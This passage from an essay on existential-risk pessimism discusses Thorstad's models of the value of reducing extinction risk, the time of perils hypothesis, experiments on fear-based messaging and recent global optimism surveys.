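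The post argues that the second figure is much too low, because nobody knows that the rate is 0.1 percent or that it will stay constant. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks Stern's rate is at least ten times too high. If we give equal weight to rates of 0.1 percent and 0.01 percent, the chance of surviving 10,000 years rises to about 18 percent, nearly all of it from the possibility that the lower rate is the true one. Uncertainty about a lasting risk makes a very long future more likely than the average rate implies, but it doesn't reduce the danger if the higher rate is the true one.

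### Why high risk can weaken the case for prevention

It seems obvious that the higher the risk, the more valuable it is to reduce it. In *High risk, low reward* (2023), Thorstad argues that this is often wrong. He starts from a simple model that he takes from Toby Ord:

1. Every century that humanity survives has the same value, v.
2. Every century carries the same risk of extinction, r.
3. The chance of surviving i centuries is (1 − r)^i, so the expected value of the future is v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + …, which adds up to v(1 − r)/r.
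4. Suppose some action cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later risks alone. The chance of surviving this century then rises by fr.
5. Surviving this century is worth v for the century itself and v(1 − r)/r for those that follow, or v/r in all.
6. The action therefore gains fr × v/r, which is fv.

The risk r has cancelled out, so halving this century's risk gains half the value of one century whether that risk is 20 percent or 2 percent. Halving a 20 percent risk adds ten percentage points to the chance of surviving this century, but survival is worth only 5v because the risk in later centuries is also high. Halving a 2 percent risk adds just one percentage point, but survival is worth 50v.

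Pessimists often argue that preventing extinction is astronomically more valuable than, say, reducing poverty, because so many people could live in the future. In this model, no action that affects only this century's risk can be worth more than v, and pessimism does nothing to raise that limit. Thorstad tries more generous assumptions, including one in which each century is worth more than the last. They help optimists far more than pessimists. The table gives the value of cutting the risk by a tenth:

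| Assumption | Risk of 20% a century | Risk of 0.2% a century |
|---|---|---|
| Every century has the same value | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| Value grows in proportion to time | 0.5v | 50v |
| Value grows with the square of time | 4.5v | 49,950v |
| Same value, but the action cuts the risk in every century | 0.56v | 56v |

A tenth of the value of a century of human life is still an enormous benefit, and Thorstad accepts that prevention could be quite valuable. If we count only the people now alive, a higher risk still makes prevention more valuable. Cutting a 20 percent risk of extinction by a tenth would save about 166 million of them on average, compared with about 17 million for a 2 percent risk. High risk weakens only the part of the case for prevention that depends on distant generations, because it makes them less likely to exist.

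For that part of the case, an optimist has more reason than a pessimist to pay for safety, which fits Ord's view that a good future is worth protecting. Giving up pessimism is then no reason to spend less on prevention, though the size of the remaining risk still affects how much that spending can achieve.

### The time of perils

Pessimists can avoid Thorstad's result if the danger is temporary. According to the *time of perils* hypothesis, which people often trace to the astronomer Carl Sagan, existential risk is high now but will fall to a low level if humanity survives the next few centuries. Surviving this century would then give us a good chance of a very long and safe future.

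Suppose the dangerous period lasts N centuries, with a risk of r in each, and that the future after it is worth S. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f then gains

fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + fr(1 − r)^(N − 1) × S

The first term is always less than v, so a very large gain has to come from the second. That term shrinks quickly as N grows, because people have to survive all the other dangerous centuries before they can enjoy the safe ones. With r at 20 percent, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth:

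| Risk per century afterwards | 2 dangerous centuries | 10 dangerous centuries | 50 dangerous centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 2.8v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 26.9v | 0.1v |

(In the text of his paper, Thorstad gives 160v for two dangerous centuries followed by a risk of 0.1 percent, but his formula and his table give 16v.)

He compares two people who each face a 20 percent chance of dying every day. One will be safe after the weekend, so she should do a great deal to survive it. The other will be safe only after a year and will almost certainly die first, so he is better off making his remaining days happy. The time of perils therefore justifies great efforts to survive it only if it is short and followed by extreme safety.

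Thorstad doubts that it will be either. Pessimists think the risk is high because technology has become so powerful. Future technology will probably be even more powerful, so they need some reason to expect safety to catch up. Thorstad examines three such reasons.

Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser. Thorstad finds this too vague to support a hundredfold or greater drop in risk. Greater international unity, for example, would make leaders consider the whole world instead of their own country. But China and India each have over 15 percent of the world's people, so either country's leader would consider fewer than seven times as many people as before.

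Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic argument is more precise. As people get richer, they value extra consumption less and survival more, so a society that spends its resources optimally will eventually put enough into safety to drive the risk toward zero. Thorstad calls this one of the best arguments for the hypothesis, but he notes that in the model the danger comes from consumption, while most pessimists fear technology itself. Safety research can also create risks, since a machine that can deflect an asteroid away from the Earth could deflect one toward it. And countries may not spend optimally, because each would rather let the others pay to protect the world.

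Settling other planets would protect people against asteroids and volcanoes, but those make up a tiny part of the risk that worries pessimists. Thorstad doubts that "a few stubborn Martian colonists" would stop a machine able to take control of the Earth.

Thorstad leaves out the argument that advanced AI could end the dangerous period, for instance by managing every other risk. This is a large omission, because many people who believe in a time of perils rely on this argument. His conclusion also became milder. In the abstract of *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, a 2022 working paper with the same model, he called the hypothesis "probably false", but in the published version he says only that it is not well supported.

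*Extinction risk and longtermism* adds that some dangers are temporary. The risk of nuclear war lasts as long as the weapons exist, but if people build an AI more intelligent than themselves and survive the transition, much of the risk from AI may be over. The post puts the chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival at 5 or 10 percent, which it acknowledges is a subjective judgment.

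The record of natural risks also gives some support to the idea that the risk to humanity could fall. Humanity's long survival shows that the risk was low for most of its history, so anyone who thinks it is high now already accepts that it can change greatly within a few generations. It may stay high, but it is hard to see why that should be thousands of times more likely than a fall.

### Is a small chance of safety enough?

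The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell thinks Thorstad is asking the wrong question, because even if the time of perils is improbable, a 1 percent chance of it could make prevention extremely valuable. His point holds in the model. Suppose there are two dangerous centuries and the risk afterwards is only one in a million per century. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth would then be worth about 16,000v. A 1 percent chance of this scenario adds 160v to the expected value of the action, which would be worth only 0.1v if the risk never fell.

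Thorstad replies that 1 percent is far too generous without an argument for it. The story requires that risk is very high now, will soon fall by a factor of perhaps 10,000 or more, and will then stay low for a million years or longer. He compares it with an invented future in which everyone has to listen to Christmas carols forever. The stakes would be huge, but nobody should give it a probability of 1 percent just because someone has described it.

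Yetter-Chappell answers that he was explaining how expected value works, not trying to prove a particular number, and that the carols are far less credible than the time of perils. His logic is right, but the number needs evidence, as Thorstad argues. At a probability of one in 10,000, the story above would still add 1.6v, but at one in a million it would add only 0.016v. Reasonable people could hold any of these probabilities, so the astronomical estimates are very fragile. The research group Rethink Priorities likewise reports in *Causes and uncertainty* that the value of work on existential risk is astronomical only under a select few assumptions.

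The case for moderate spending is much stronger because, like the case for seat belts, it can be based on the benefits to people alive now.

### Does talk of doom make people give up?

A person's attitude can also matter because of its effects. Pinker argues that talk of doom makes people fatalistic, and cites as evidence a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries. Most respondents who thought our way of life would probably end within a century agreed that the outlook was so grim that people should concentrate on themselves and their loved ones.

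The same survey also contains evidence for the opposite view. Melanie Randle and Richard Eckersley reported in the journal *Futures* in 2015 that about half of all respondents agreed with the grim statement, but nearly 80 percent agreed that we need to transform our way of life to create a better future. At least a quarter must therefore have agreed with both. The survey did not measure whether respondents acted on these beliefs.

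The philosopher Phil Torres (now Émile P. Torres) replies to Pinker that fear can be a great motivator, and that Torres began studying existential risk out of worry about it. This example is no better evidence than Pinker's survey, because people paralysed by fear would be unlikely to write about existential risk.

Experiments are more useful because researchers can give different messages to similar people. In a 2015 review of 127 articles, mostly about health, Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues found that frightening messages change people's attitudes, intentions and behaviour. The average effect was modest, with a typical recipient responding more strongly than about 61 percent of people who did not get such a message. The messages worked better when they also told people what they could do about the danger, and the review found no general tendency for fear to backfire.

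But people can protect their own health, whereas no individual can prevent a global catastrophe. In a more relevant 2024 experiment on climate change, Madalina Vlasceanu, Kimberly Doell and colleagues tested 11 approaches on more than 59,000 people in 63 countries. Gloomy messages increased people's sharing of climate change information the most, by about 12 percent. But none of the approaches made people do more of a tedious task that paid for planting trees, and several made them do less.

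Good news can weaken motivation too. In 2016 Matthew Hornsey and Kelly Fielding found that reading about progress in cutting carbon emissions made people less motivated to help cut them, apparently because the news reduced their distress.

This evidence favors Torres's view that fear can move people to act, though it does so most reliably when the action is easy or protects them. There is little sign of the widespread fatalism that Pinker worries about, although a short experiment can't measure what years of gloomy news might do. None of these studies tested warnings of extinction.

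Despite their dispute, Pinker and Torres both approve of what the economist Paul Romer calls conditional optimism. A conditional optimist is like a child who thinks she can have a treehouse if she finds some wood and persuades her friends to help, rather than a child waiting for presents. This attitude fits a wide range of probabilities, since it requires only that effort can make a difference.

### Is the public becoming less pessimistic?

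The polling company Ipsos interviewed 23,642 adults in 30 countries in October and November 2025 for its *Predictions 2026 Report*. On average, 71 percent were optimistic that 2026 would be better than 2025. The figure had been between 75 and 80 percent in every survey since 2012 before it fell to 65 percent at the end of 2022. Most of the recovery since then had happened by the end of 2023, and optimism has hardly changed in the past two years.

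These figures are weak evidence about hopes for the world, because the full question asked whether 2026 would be a better year "for me". People tend to be gloomier about their country and the world than about their own lives. Half of the respondents said 2025 had been a bad year for them and their families, but 66 percent said it had been bad for their country. Only 49 percent expected a stronger global economy in 2026, down from 61 percent in the survey at the end of 2021. Answers also varied widely between countries. In Indonesia 84 percent thought people in their country would start to feel more optimistic about the long-term future, compared with 17 percent in France.

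In another global survey, 40 percent of respondents expected a more troubled world in 2026, 26 percent expected a more peaceful one, and 28 percent expected no great change, according to The Irish Times' *Ireland among world’s 10 most pessimistic countries, survey finds* (2026).

Both surveys are about expectations for a single year, and people's answers probably depend heavily on recent prices and wars. Someone could expect a bad 2026 and still think their grandchildren will live better than they do.
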